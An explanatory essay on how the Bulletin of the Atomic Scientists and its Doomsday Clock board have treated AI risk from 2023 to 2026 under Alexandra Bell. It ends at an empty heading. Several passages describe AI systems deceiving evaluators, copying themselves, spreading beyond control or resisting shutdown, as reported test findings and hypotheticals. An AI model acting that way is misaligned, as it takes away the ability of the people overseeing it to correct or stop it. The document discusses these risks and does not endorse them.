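# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI and Disruptive Technology under Alexandra Bell

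## The Bulletin, the Doomsday Clock and AI before Alexandra Bell

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit that publishes on human-made threats to humanity, with offices at the University of Chicago. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945. It runs a website, publishes a magazine six times a year and holds public events, but most people know it for the Doomsday Clock, which shows each year how close humanity is to destroying itself, expressed as time left to midnight. In January 2026 the Clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Alexandra Bell, a former US arms-control diplomat, has been the Bulletin's president and chief executive since February 2025. The Bulletin already covered artificial intelligence when she arrived, though its leaders had not ranked AI alongside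 nuclear war and climate change.

### From the bomb to disruptive technologies

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) dates its founding to 10 December 1945, four months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to its *About us* page, the founders aimed to urge fellow scientists to help shape policy and to help the public understand what the bombings meant. Eugene Rabinowitch, the first editor, compared modern science to Pandora's box and expected the bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents" to come out of it. People at the Bulletin have used that line ever since, usually when they wanted to cover a new subject.

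The Clock began as a cover design in 1947, when the newsletter became a magazine and the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew a clock face at seven minutes to midnight. She chose the time because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Two years later the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and the editor moved the hand, making the Clock a running judgement of the nuclear danger. The hand went to two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and back to seventeen in 1991, when they signed a treaty to cut their arsenals. For its first sixty years the Clock was about nuclear weapons.

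That ended in 2007. Kennette Benedict, who had become executive director in 2005, describes the change in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin, 2025), an interview with the Bulletin's then editor, John Mecklin. She found a magazine that was "all over the map", with pieces on human rights and regional conflicts, and wanted to bring it back to science. For her, that meant adding climate change and other technologies to the Clock. Some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* objected that this would dilute the mission. Benedict replied that the founders had always written about technology in general. The Bulletin had also run a cover story on global warming in 1978. Board members were still arguing about the change when Mecklin joined in 2011. Both arguments apply to AI almost unchanged.

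The Bulletin brought AI into its coverage by renaming one of its three subject areas. In 2011 these were nuclear, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity later became "disruptive technologies", which now covers AI, disinformation, military space technology and, in some of the Bulletin's texts, biotechnology. Mecklin had attended evening talks at an AI institute in about 2006 and become convinced that the field would matter, so he saw the new heading as a chance to cover it. "What could be more disruptive than advances in artificial intelligence?" he asked Benedict. The early articles dealt with ethics, and Mecklin says they made the Bulletin a place for people who worried that a machine superintelligence might one day kill everyone.

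The new heading still ranked below the other two. In 2020 Mecklin put the Bulletin's focus at about 40 percent nuclear and 40 percent climate, and described disruptive technologies as a "threat multiplier" of those two, according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview with him in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. A threat multiplier makes other dangers, such as nuclear war, more likely or harder to manage, while an existential risk could end humanity by itself. The Bulletin uses "existential risk" loosely, to cover not only extinction but also the end of civilisation, which people might survive, but without electricity or working governments.

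### Who decides what

In 2008 Benedict split the Bulletin's single board in two. A governing board took over finances and communications, and the Science and Security Board, a panel of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, took over the Clock. The Science and Security Board also serves as the Bulletin's editorial advisory board (Starkey, 2024). Before setting the Clock, it consults the Board of Sponsors, a separate body of eminent supporters whose first chair was J. Robert Oppenheimer. The sponsors include eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

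The editor-in-chief runs the journalism. Mecklin took that post in 2014 and held it into 2026, when Salon (2026) reported that he was retiring after fifteen years at the Bulletin. Sharon Weinberger has succeeded him. Mecklin also edited the board's Clock statements, so the journalism and the Clock are less separate in practice than they are formally. The Bulletin's rules for hiring fellows give a fair idea of how the editor and the chief executive share authority. *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026) invited applications for fellowships in biosecurity and in disruptive technology and AI. The editor-in-chief picks the fellows in consultation with the chief executive and the editorial staff.

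The Bulletin's chief executive announces the Doomsday Clock's setting, but others decide it. When Rachel Bronson took the top job, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) made her responsible for directing and managing its publishing programmes, events and public communications, "including announcements about the Doomsday Clock". When an interviewer for the Tennessee World Affairs Council's *Oppenheimer* (2023) asked Bronson whether she owned the title of keeper of the Doomsday Clock, she laughed and named "My Science and Security Board" instead.

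Bronson said she opened the board's in-person talks each November by asking whether humanity was safer or at greater risk compared with the previous year and with all the years since the Clock began. A chief executive can therefore frame the question and choose the words used to present the answer to the public, but the board sets the Clock's time and is responsible for the written statement that accompanies it.

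### How the board arrives at a number

Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, described the procedure in February 2026 on *Doom Debates*, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. The members divide into groups by subject, and each group writes a white paper. Then the whole board meets, and each group presents what happened in its field over the past year and what worries it. Holz said the biologists have lately been the most frightening. The board considers whether the year made things better or worse, counting every way civilisation could end, and talks until it agrees on one number, with "no math involved."

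He would like there to be some. He has been working on what he calls a doomsday equation, and has found that the links between dangers matter more than the dangers themselves. Each risk alone gives a reasonable-sounding figure, but even weak links between risks change the total radically. The equation is so far a private exercise, and the board does not use it.

No formula sets the Clock, so nobody can convert a move from 89 seconds to 85 into a probability, and Holz says the Clock is not a prediction. Bronson said the board uses its past settings to calibrate the message it wants to send. Readers also can't work out from the 85-second setting how much AI contributed to it. They have to rely on the board's written statement, which Bronson urged people to read and, if they wished, dispute.

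The yearly question also works better for events that a board can date and count, such as wars, weapons tests and lapsed treaties. The gravest fears about AI concern things that have mostly not happened yet. These include misalignment, when an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intend, and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop such a system. Holz told Shapira that the board tries not to be "too much in the business of projecting" and looks instead at what happened in the past year. A board that works this way will tend to be late to respond to AI, whatever its members privately believe.

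### What the Bulletin's leaders thought of AI in 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in late 2022, made the matter hard to put off. In May 2023 *Newsweek* ran an article Bronson had co-written, "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". At the end of that month leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. A week later Mike Laws of the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked Mecklin whether AI counted towards the Clock in its own right or only where it involved nuclear weapons.

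Mecklin told CJR that the board had discussed where threats overlap, including the automation of weapons and of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems used to warn of a nuclear attack and to decide on and carry out a launch. He said experts disagreed about whether and when superintelligence would come, and that board members had discussed this disagreement. AI therefore already counted as a concern where it affected nuclear weapons, but Mecklin reported no conclusion about AI as a danger by itself. He thought the extinction warnings were useful if they got governments to start drawing up rules.

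Two months later Bronson told the Tennessee World Affairs Council that she expected the board to spend much of its next round on AI, including whether it was an existential threat in itself, and added that there were "some questions about whether it is". She was more struck by a narrower worry she had heard from an AI expert on the Board of Sponsors. Even if a human always makes the final decision to launch, AI processes information so fast that it shortens the time for deciding, while diplomacy exists largely to lengthen that time. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, which may be why it appealed to people who had spent their careers on nuclear weapons.

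The magazine's September 2023 issue was about AI and was titled "The hype, peril, and promise of artificial intelligence". In its newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) said the question was whether people could manage AI so that its benefits far outweighed its harms. ChatGPT wrote the introduction for Mecklin. The editors were not running a campaign, as the same newsletter promoted an article by two professors who thought that anyone worried about humanity should be more scared of humans than of AI.

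In January 2024 the board kept the Clock at 90 seconds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024) called the idea of existential risk from AI "highly contested". Bronson was blunter on 6 February, at a public event in Chicago with Holz. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported her saying that the board was "not yet convinced that it is an existential threat". Shapira later played a recording, apparently of the same event, in which Bronson said that AI's own leaders were having their Oppenheimer moment, and that the Bulletin knew that feeling and ought to listen. But she said the board was not yet convinced that AI was "not just a tool that individuals still have control over".

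Her test was whether people could control AI. As long as they can direct and stop a system, its dangers come from whoever is using it, and AI remains a threat multiplier. Speaking for the board, she left the verdict open with the word "yet". Holz agreed with her that evening, saying the uncertainty was too great for him to see AI as a current existential threat. He then called misinformation and disinformation, which AI could make worse, an existential threat. He explained that social media would not kill everyone by itself, but that it makes the truth very hard to pick out. In the Bulletin's own vocabulary that is a threat multiplier, so if disinformation counts as an existential threat on those grounds, it is hard to see why AI could not.

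Shapira has a different complaint about Bronson's remark. He told Holz that belief comes in degrees, and that "not yet convinced" could mean the speaker puts the chance at one in a thousand or one in five. Holz called this fair, but said in her defence that the Bulletin has to give the public one number and a clear message, and that the field had changed since she spoke.

Despite this hesitation, the Bulletin included AI in its description of itself. The Associated Press (2018) quoted Bronson listing the organisation's issues as "nuclear, climate, disruptive technology". An older version of the Bulletin's mission text, preserved in Fairewinds' *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists the misuse of artificial intelligence among the threats facing humanity. In January 2025, weeks before Bell took over, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Subscribe to the Bulletin* page offered readers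 coverage of "disruptive technologies, such as artificial intelligence and advances in biological research".

### Bell's appointment

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) announced in its newsletter of 16 May 2024 that Bronson would step down at the end of the year, after nearly ten years in charge. She stayed until January 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Rachel Bronson* profile, and remains a senior adviser. On 28 January 2025 the Bulletin announced that the Clock stood at 89 seconds to midnight. On 3 February it named Bell president and chief executive, as Katrina Miller (2025) reported in the *New York Times* article *It's 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job*. The first Clock setting of Bell's tenure was therefore 85 seconds, in January 2026.

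Bell came from nuclear diplomacy. She joined the State Department under President Obama and worked on ratifying New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. From 2017 to 2021 she was senior policy director at two Washington advocacy groups, the Council for a Livable World and its sister organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, according to the Women's Media Center's *Alexandra Bell* profile. She returned to the State Department in January 2021 as a deputy assistant secretary, and later managed its offices for strategic stability and multilateral nuclear affairs. In the last two years of the Biden administration she led the American delegation to the P5 Process, which Miller describes as the only forum where the United States, China and Russia were still discussing how to reduce nuclear risk.

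## Bell's case for including AI in the Bulletin's mission

Bell has mostly made her case for including AI in passing. Her interviews published between February 2025 and May 2026 are largely about nuclear weapons, and some include a sentence or two on AI. In March 2026 she gave a speech on AI to a conference of web developers. Her argument is fairly consistent. She says AI's dangers belong with the others the Bulletin covers because people made AI, though she puts nuclear war first among those dangers. She also argues that AI affects nuclear, biological and climate risks, so experts in all these fields have to work together. In her view, AI can do good as well as harm, and it may be developing faster than anyone can understand or govern it.

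### A danger that people made

The week before she took over, Bell told Miller that the Bulletin was trying to "facilitate a public reckoning with human-made existential risk". She did not mention AI in that answer, but the phrase "human-made" allows an organisation founded in response to the atomic bomb to take up AI. Mecklin used nearly the same phrase in December 2025, when he told Benedict that nobody else covered "man-made existential risks".

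The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* says the mission covers "all human-caused existential threats" and names artificial intelligence among them. This is the institution's text, not Bell's. The older mission statement listed the *misuse* of artificial intelligence. Dropping that word extends the mission to systems that go wrong without anyone misusing them, though whoever edited the sentence may only have wanted to tidy it.

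Under either wording, a danger must be both human-made and existential to qualify. AI is obviously human-made. Bronson left open in 2024 whether it is existential, and Bell has not clearly settled the question. When she presented the Clock in January 2026, CBS News quoted her on "the existential risks that endanger us all" and paraphrased her as saying that the risks from nuclear weapons, climate change and disruptive technologies were growing. That makes disruptive technologies, as a group, an existential risk. 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) reports Bell as saying that more people were reading about "the existential risks of technology like AI", but that phrase is the reporter's.

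### Overlapping risks

Bell's better argument is that the dangers are connected. She told Miller that nuclear experts could not solve the nuclear problem alone this time and would have to talk to experts in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and climate change. "These risk areas are overlapping", she said, and they needed a kind of coordination nobody had quite mastered.

She went further later in 2025 in *Raising Awareness and Building Community is Key to Reducing Nuclear Threat*, an interview with Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work on nuclear risk and once employed her. She said that climate change affects nuclear risk and biosecurity, while "emerging and disruptive technologies affect everything". She called the arrival of AI "a change in the security environment", having earlier used almost the same words to describe the dawn of the nuclear age, which she called a "massive"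 change.

If this is right, it answers the old complaint that new subjects dilute the Bulletin's mission, because nobody could cover nuclear weapons properly without also covering AI. The argument justifies articles about AI in early-warning systems, in disinformation during a crisis or in the design of pathogens, but it gives no reason to cover an AI system that might be dangerous with no weapon or pathogen involved.

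Bell was also much more specific about climate than about AI. She told Miller that a warming world could lead to mass migration, then conflict between states, and so a higher chance of nuclear war. She gave Ploughshares a second route to nuclear war, in which melting permafrost releases old pathogens, a pandemic follows, and countries fight over its effects. She did not describe a chain that starts with AI in either interview. She said only that AI was connected to the nuclear threat, and that people who worried about it should realise this.

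Bell also called on governments to cooperate. According to Truthout (2025), she was one of the chief organisers of a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago in July 2025. *How to avoid nuclear war in an era of AI and misinformation*, Witze's feature for *Nature*, reports that the participants called on all nations to openly discuss the scientific and military implications of AI with each other. Bell helped bring about that recommendation, but her own remark to *Nature*, that the world had come to "a reckoning point" eighty years into the nuclear age, was not about AI.

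In a December article, Bell criticised the Trump administration's National Security Strategy for almost entirely ignoring existential risks, according to a summary in the Bulletin's newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). She thought a world of purely self-interested countries was "the quickest way to make sure the Doomsday Clock strikes midnight".

### The DrupalCon keynote

Bell's fullest known treatment of AI is her keynote on 25 March 2026 at DrupalCon Chicago, a conference for people who build websites with Drupal, a free publishing system. The main account is *When the Clock Ticks Closer* (2026), a blog post by Acquia, a company that sells Drupal services. The post paraphrases Bell throughout and mixes her points with the company's own. One sentence attributes the risk to a lack of adequate human oversight of AI rather than to AI itself. That would be an important concession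 from Bell, but the sentence appears in a passage about Drupal and reads as Acquia's opinion.

According to Acquia, Bell told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer whose early-warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov distrusted the data and broke protocol by not treating the alarm as real. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Bell's 2025 interviews had lacked such a concrete link between automated systems and nuclear war.

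The story supports keeping a person in charge of the decision, but it doesn't show that a person is enough. Petrov was able to doubt the warning and had a little time to do so, and Bronson had already worried in 2023 that AI would take that time away. Slovic and Lin (2026) have since made a similar case in the Bulletin. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that current AI systems could amplify the blind spots in human judgement, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. An officer in Petrov's position might then still have the final decision but be much less able to make it well.

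Bell also described AI's environmental harms: data centres drawing power and water from communities already short of them, damage from extracting raw materials, and growing piles of electronic waste. These harms come from AI working as intended, and they bear more on the Bulletin's climate work than on its nuclear work. She told the audience not to panic or be passive, and to demand accountability from leaders and industry.

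The claim about speed is less clearly Bell's own. Drupal's *The Security Implications of AI* (2026), the programme notice for the talk, describes AI as evolving "faster than our ability to understand them, much less control them". Bell may have written or approved that sentence, but the notice refers to her in the third person, and conference organisers often write such texts. The notice also urges governments and civil society to weigh the costs and benefits of expanding AI. Bell had earlier made a related point in her own words, telling Ploughshares that AI could be used "both for good and bad".

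### Nuclear war comes first

Bell openly ranks nuclear risk above the other threats. "If we get the nuclear problem wrong, nothing else matters," she told Miller, explaining that an American or Russian intercontinental missile can hit any target on Earth in about 33 minutes, whereas climate change is a longer-term problem. She told Ploughshares that she personally thought nuclear risk was the most dangerous because of the speed and scope of the devastation, but that nobody should stop paying attention to the other threats. She repeated the point to Truthout in late 2025.

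Her essay for the Bulletin's anniversary issue that December, "Eighty years and 89 seconds", was part of the same campaign. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) placed it in the issue's nuclear section, with a summary about every nuclear challenge "trending in the wrong direction". Other writers contributed the section on disruptive technology. In their introduction to the nuclear section, the editors presented her as one of its experts.

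The pattern held in 2026. The Reuters report on the new Clock setting, carried by the Shepparton News, attributes the concerns about AI in military systems, biological threats and disinformation to "the scientists". Bell spoke about a global failure of leadership and then at length about nuclear weapons. In the official press release, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reposted as *Failure of Leadership* (2026), she spoke generally of rising catastrophic risks and declining cooperation. Roberts (2026) interviewed her that May about arms control for the Carnegie Corporation article *A New Nuclear Age*. In that article, AI was brought up by Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, who asked whether leaders in a crisis should be getting an AI system's assessments of what was happening.

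Roberts also says Bell sits on the Science and Security Board. If so, she helps decide the Clock's setting and also announces it.

The argument that "nothing else matters" holds for any danger that could end civilisation, so it can't put one such danger above another. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to kill everyone could say the same about AI. Bell's point about speed does separate nuclear war from climate change, but it doesn't obviously separate nuclear war from an AI disaster, which might also be quick. A better reason for her to put nuclear war first is that fearing it doesn't require any forecast about future technology. Roberts gives the current world total as 12,187 nuclear warheads, and governments could use many of them today.

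Bell treats AI chiefly as a threat multiplier. In the interviews where she explains why AI matters, she focuses on how it worsens other dangers, above all the nuclear one. She does not discuss misalignment in them, or a system that its makers cannot stop. The closest reference to loss of control is the clause in Drupal's programme notice, where "control" could simply mean regulation.

Others have been blunter in the Bulletin. In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported on a Vatican meeting where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned that AI combined with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over existential decisions. They called on the public to act before control was lost entirely. Even this warning is mainly about people handing decisions over to machines rather than machines taking them.

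### Does making a thing mean being able to control it?

"We have time left to fix the problems we ourselves have created," Bell said in January 2026 (UChicago News, 2026). Her hope rests on a premise the Bulletin has long relied on, that people can control these dangers because people created them.

The premise works well for nuclear weapons. A warhead has no aims and does not resist being dismantled. It can go off by accident, and an officer can act on a false alarm, but any nuclear war would depend on things that people built, deployed and can take apart. Governments can count and inspect warheads, and they have cut the worldwide total from a peak of some 70,000. "We've done this before," Bell told Truthout, crediting decades of public pressure for agreements such as the 1963 test ban.

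The idea that people can stop what they started already works less well for the Bulletin's other subjects. People caused global warming, but if thawing permafrost releases a pathogen, as in Bell's example, cutting emissions will not stop it from spreading.

An AI system that escaped control would be an even harder case. Developers do not write a large model's behaviour line by line. They train it, then test it to find out what it does, and they may not learn what goals it is really pursuing. A warhead does nothing to stay in service, but if an AI system could copy itself, deceive its testers or work around attempts to shut it down, the fact that people had built it would be little help. If the sentence in the programme notice is Bell's own view, she has partly conceded this, because people who cannot understand a technology are in a poor position to fix it.

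Bell could reply in two ways, though she has not set out either at length. One is to argue, as Slovic and Lin do, that the urgent danger does not depend on a machine escaping human control. Governments choose whether to put AI into warning systems and into the advice their leaders receive, and they can choose not to. Panda told Roberts that nuclear states already agree to some degree that AI should not decide on the use of nuclear weapons. This reply preserves both the premise and Bell's order of priority. But it does not resolve the concern about loss of control, because the fact that AI could cause a nuclear war without superintelligence is no evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

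The other reply, which meets the objection more directly, is that people can still decide what to build, how fast and under what rules, even if they may not be able to control every system once it is built. Advanced AI depends on companies, chips and data centres, whose use of power and water Bell complained about at DrupalCon, and governments can find and regulate all of these. On this reading, her advice to demand accountability from industry would be a way to keep control while people still have it, and "time left" would be literal, because people must fix the problem before the dangerous system exists.

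Bell told Ploughshares that governments began to build structures and restraints around nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them very close to catastrophe. By then they had lived with the bomb for seventeen years. She also said that the trick was to get people talking "before a crisis happens". The world had a near miss with nuclear weapons and time to learn from it, but it might get neither with an AI system that nobody could switch off.

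## How the 2026 Doomsday Clock statement treats AI

On 27 January 2026 the Science and Security Board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, its first setting since Bell took over. The board wrote about AI in nuclear decisions, in the design of pathogens and in disinformation, and about governments loosening the rules. It did not give an AI system that nobody can switch off as a reason for the move. It also dropped its discussion from 2024 and 2025 of whether AI could threaten humanity by itself, although the statement's opening paragraph includes AI in a list of "existential risks".

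### What the board wrote

The statement has a main text and a separate page on each subject. In the main text, the Bulletin accuses Russia, China, the United States and others of undermining the cooperation needed against "apocalyptic dangers". Its examples are nuclear war, climate change, misused biotechnology and "the potential threat of artificial intelligence", the only one of the four it describes as potential.

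The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) contains most of the detail. The board considers AI fairly harmless in military logistics and planning, but worrying in command and control, especially of nuclear weapons. It cites the head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, as saying that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that support the decision. The board adds that even then "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger". Users can't inspect the reasoning of a black-box system, so an officer has little basis for overruling one that reports an attack.

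The same page's only comment on pathogens is that "some researchers are concerned". The board's biologists were much more definite. The Bulletin's *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) states that AI models trained on genomes can now design new viruses that work, that few safeguards exist, and that attackers have the advantage of surprise. The board concluded that the risk of harm from misuse had grown over the past year, and that companies had few if any incentives to put safety first.

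The longest AI passage is about disinformation, including deepfakes (faked videos made with AI), Russian and Chinese campaigns that use them, and social media companies that are giving up on moderating content. The board also criticises President Trump for sharing AI-generated videos about "medbeds", an imaginary medical technology from a conspiracy theory. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist who took part in the announcement, spoke of "an information Armageddon", according to KSL's *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever*.

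The board also criticized governments. The Trump administration had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety, a move the board called "a dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety". The American government and AI lobbyists were also pressing the EU to delay or weaken parts of its AI Act, the first broad law on the technology.

The main text proposes two remedies that involve AI: talks between the United States, Russia and China on guidelines for AI in their militaries, above all in nuclear command and control, and international cooperation to reduce the risk of anyone using AI to create biological threats. Neither proposal covers how companies should build, test or contain their most advanced systems.

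### What changed since 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that experts disagreed about existential risk from AI, and argued that AI can do physical harm only when linked to devices that act on the physical world. Connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would endanger humanity, the board wrote, but "the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". It attributed the danger to bad human decisions. Common Dreams quoted a stronger version from the main 2024 text, which said that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity".

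The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' next statement, *Closer than ever* (2025), came out in January 2025, just before Bell's appointment. In 2024 the board had attributed to "other experts" the view that existential risk from AI was "highly speculative". In 2025 it adopted that view, at least for AI as a threat by itself, but added that the dangers, "existential or otherwise", would increase with each generation of models. The board also revised its argument about physical links and now held that AI could do harm through a device or through "decisions that humans make about that world". This is a large concession, because it means that a system able to persuade or deceive people could do harm without controlling a device.

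The 2026 statement omits all of this, including the warning about extinction and the grounds for doubting it. In 2025, the board wrote that increasingly sophisticated language models had led to "an intense public debate about the possible existential risks". The 2026 version refers to "significant public debate about potential risks" and attributes it partly to the models' tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. The text does not show why the board made these changes. It may have no longer believed the phrase "highly speculative" and been unable to agree on a replacement, or it may have decided to keep to what it could document.

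Other passages barely changed. The sentence about Strategic Command is identical in both years and still says that the commander "recently" made the remark, which was at least a year old by 2026. The board used firmer language on disinformation. In 2025 it wrote that AI's distortion of information "may be" an important factor in preventing the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and in 2026 that it "will likely remain an important obstacle".

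The 2026 statement is less specific about military AI than the 2025 statement, which cited AI targeting systems in Ukraine, Israel's reported use of AI to draw up target lists in Gaza, Russian plans to put AI into nuclear command and control, and American plans for thousands of autonomous weapons. The 2026 statement lists military uses only in general terms. Its evidence on biology is more specific than the previous year's, with new genome models as the main example.

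The clearest change is in the board's view of governments. In both 2024 and 2025, it wrote that many countries were "fortunately" starting to regulate AI, and cited the EU's rules and President Biden's executive order. In 2026, it complained that Trump had revoked the order. He had done so on 20 January 2025, eight days before the board published its 2025 statement praising the order.

### Did 2025 make things better or worse?

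Holz told Shapira that this is the board's basic question every year. For AI in nuclear decisions, a board member could fairly quickly list the developments on each side. During 2025 the United States, Russia and China were all bringing AI into their armed forces, and Washington had no replacement for the safety order that the board thought adequate. On the other side, the UN now had its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. CND Salisbury's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, December 22nd 2025* (2025), a British peace group's copy of the Bulletin's newsletter, promotes an article about the resolution. A board member would probably conclude that things had got worse, and anyone who disagreed could name the item they thought the board had misjudged.

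The board can assess nuclear risk even though nobody launched a weapon, by looking for steps that experts largely agree make nuclear war more likely.

Loss of control is much harder to judge in this way. No AI system had escaped its makers and caused a catastrophe by January 2026, but that is weak evidence of safety, just as a year without nuclear war doesn't prove that nuclear weapons are safe. The board would need some equivalent of warhead counts and lapsed treaties. The best candidates are test results, such as those showing a model deceiving its evaluators or interfering with an attempt to shut it down. Holz told Shapira that misalignment was already visible in some AI systems and that he was alarmed to see predicted problems emerge.

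But researchers disagree about what such results mean. A test may be so contrived that it reveals little about ordinary use, or a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. A newer model might fail less often and still be more dangerous, because it can do more when it does fail. Students at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, which Holz also runs, have been unable to reproduce some published findings on AI safety. Two board members could therefore look at the same year of results and reach opposite conclusions, with no agreed way to decide between them.

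Nobody can work out how much AI contributed to the four-second move, even through its use in nuclear decisions. Mawson (2026), in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’*, reported that AI was partly responsible. That is fair, since the board listed AI, but it also had many other reasons. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the Bulletin cited in particular the coming expiry of New START. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) describes military operations in three regions under the shadow of nuclear weapons, and mentions AI only briefly, in reference to the race to deploy new military applications. The nuclear news alone might have been enough to move the Clock.

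Even with a formula, it would be hard to assign each danger a share of the total risk, because shares add up properly only when dangers act separately, and the board worries about AI largely because it makes other dangers worse. Holz asked Shapira how he would classify a war that began because an AI system in command and control hallucinated. Suppose, hypothetically, that a faulty AI adviser doubles the chance that a crisis ends in a launch. Removing the AI would halve the risk and removing the weapons would eliminate it, so AI would account for 50 percent of the danger and the weapons for 100 percent, a total of 150 percent.

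### Shapira's objection

Interviewing Holz in February 2026, Shapira complained that the Bulletin talked about people misusing AI but had never explicitly acknowledged misalignment. He thought a company might build a system that could run for a long time without instructions, and that the system might spread through other people's computers without a working off switch. He compared this to the Morris worm, a 1980s program that spread across the early internet after its author lost control of it.

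Holz agreed "completely" that all of this was a concern. He said of misalignment that "we may not explicitly list it", but that it was one of the reasons the board described AI as a growing danger, and that he expected the board to be more specific in future years. When Shapira said that the statement had given the subject too little attention, Holz answered that the statement called for regulation and guardrails, and that the alignment problem was "underneath that", at least in his own mind when he read it.

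This argument has some merit. The revoked executive order and the EU's AI Act both dealt with the companies that develop AI, so the board's complaints about them make sense for someone worried about misalignment. But they make just as much sense for someone worried only about misuse. A reader can't tell which the board meant, and can't dispute an unstated concern. Shapira was right that the board's formal proposals would do nothing about a dangerous system with no connection to weapons or biology.

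Shapira also asked Holz to put a number on the risk. Shapira's own estimate was about a 50 percent chance of superintelligent AI escaping human control by 2050. Holz said he would "probably end up in the ten percent range or twenty percent", with big uncertainties, and was open to the possibility that the figure should be much higher. Shapira later restated this as a 10 to 20 percent chance of misaligned AI killing everybody. Holz did not correct him, but Holz's earlier answer had not clearly meant that. Shapira had first asked about doom and then about loss of control, and Holz said he was "more fuzzy" on what would happen once people could no longer turn a system off. His estimate is best read as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, with extinction as one possible outcome.

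It was also Holz's personal estimate. The board has published no probability for AI, and its members may differ widely. At least one member, Jon Wolfsthal, has publicly taken a stronger line than the statement. Shapira read out Wolfsthal's endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Wolfsthal called it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to "global human annihilation". Holz said the endorsement was consistent with the board's statement because both called on governments to act. They do, but the board's reasons are far milder.

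Shapira thought AI was in a category of its own. He argued that the world had muddled through with nuclear weapons for decades and might do so for decades more, even at a risk of perhaps 1 percent a year. He said superintelligence might be only a few years away, that nobody knew how to control it, and that there would be no second attempt. Holz disagreed sharply about nuclear weapons. He thought humanity's odds of surviving the Cold War had probably been worse than even, and said an arms race among three powers would be less stable than one between two. He saw a "cloud of uncertainty" around AI, with superintelligence possibly decades away.

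Holz defended the board's even-handedness: "We treat them all equally because they're all equally a concern." Bell, who ranks nuclear war first, does not go that far. But Shapira's own figures support Holz's view. A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to roughly a one-in-five chance of nuclear war by 2050, which is about what Holz gave for uncontrolled AI. Someone who accepts Holz's estimate for AI therefore has good reason to treat the two dangers as comparable, but someone who accepts Shapira's 50 percent does not.

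The two men were closer on policy. Holz said a pause in AI development would probably be good for the world. He doubted it was achievable, given the money and rivalry involved, and compared it to the abolition of nuclear weapons, a goal many people share while working on arms control. The board's statement does not mention a pause.

### The opposite objection

Other critics think people already talk too much about AI killing everyone. The board reported this view in 2024, when it wrote that some experts thought such talk "distracts from real and immediate non-existential risks". 404 Media ran a sceptical article about the Clock in January 2026. Its writer had followed the Clock for a decade and now felt "numb and cynical". The writer complained of "massive resource-sucking datacenters" built for an unwanted technology that its makers describe as a path to superintelligence.

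The argument about distraction appears more fully in articles aimed at the AI industry. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In October, Ball’s *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argued that the industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

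Neither argument weakens the 2026 statement much, because the board wrote almost entirely about AI tools that people were already using or could soon misuse. These critics could fairly ask for more on present harms. The page on disruptive technologies doesn't mention the power and water that data centres consume, which Bell raised at DrupalCon two months later, or include the passage from 2024 on governments using AI to monitor and repress their citizens. Ball's suspicion of the industry is a good reason to check what AI companies claim, but it can't show that the claims are false. It also has less force against Holz, whose job is studying black holes.

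### New board members and a stronger warning

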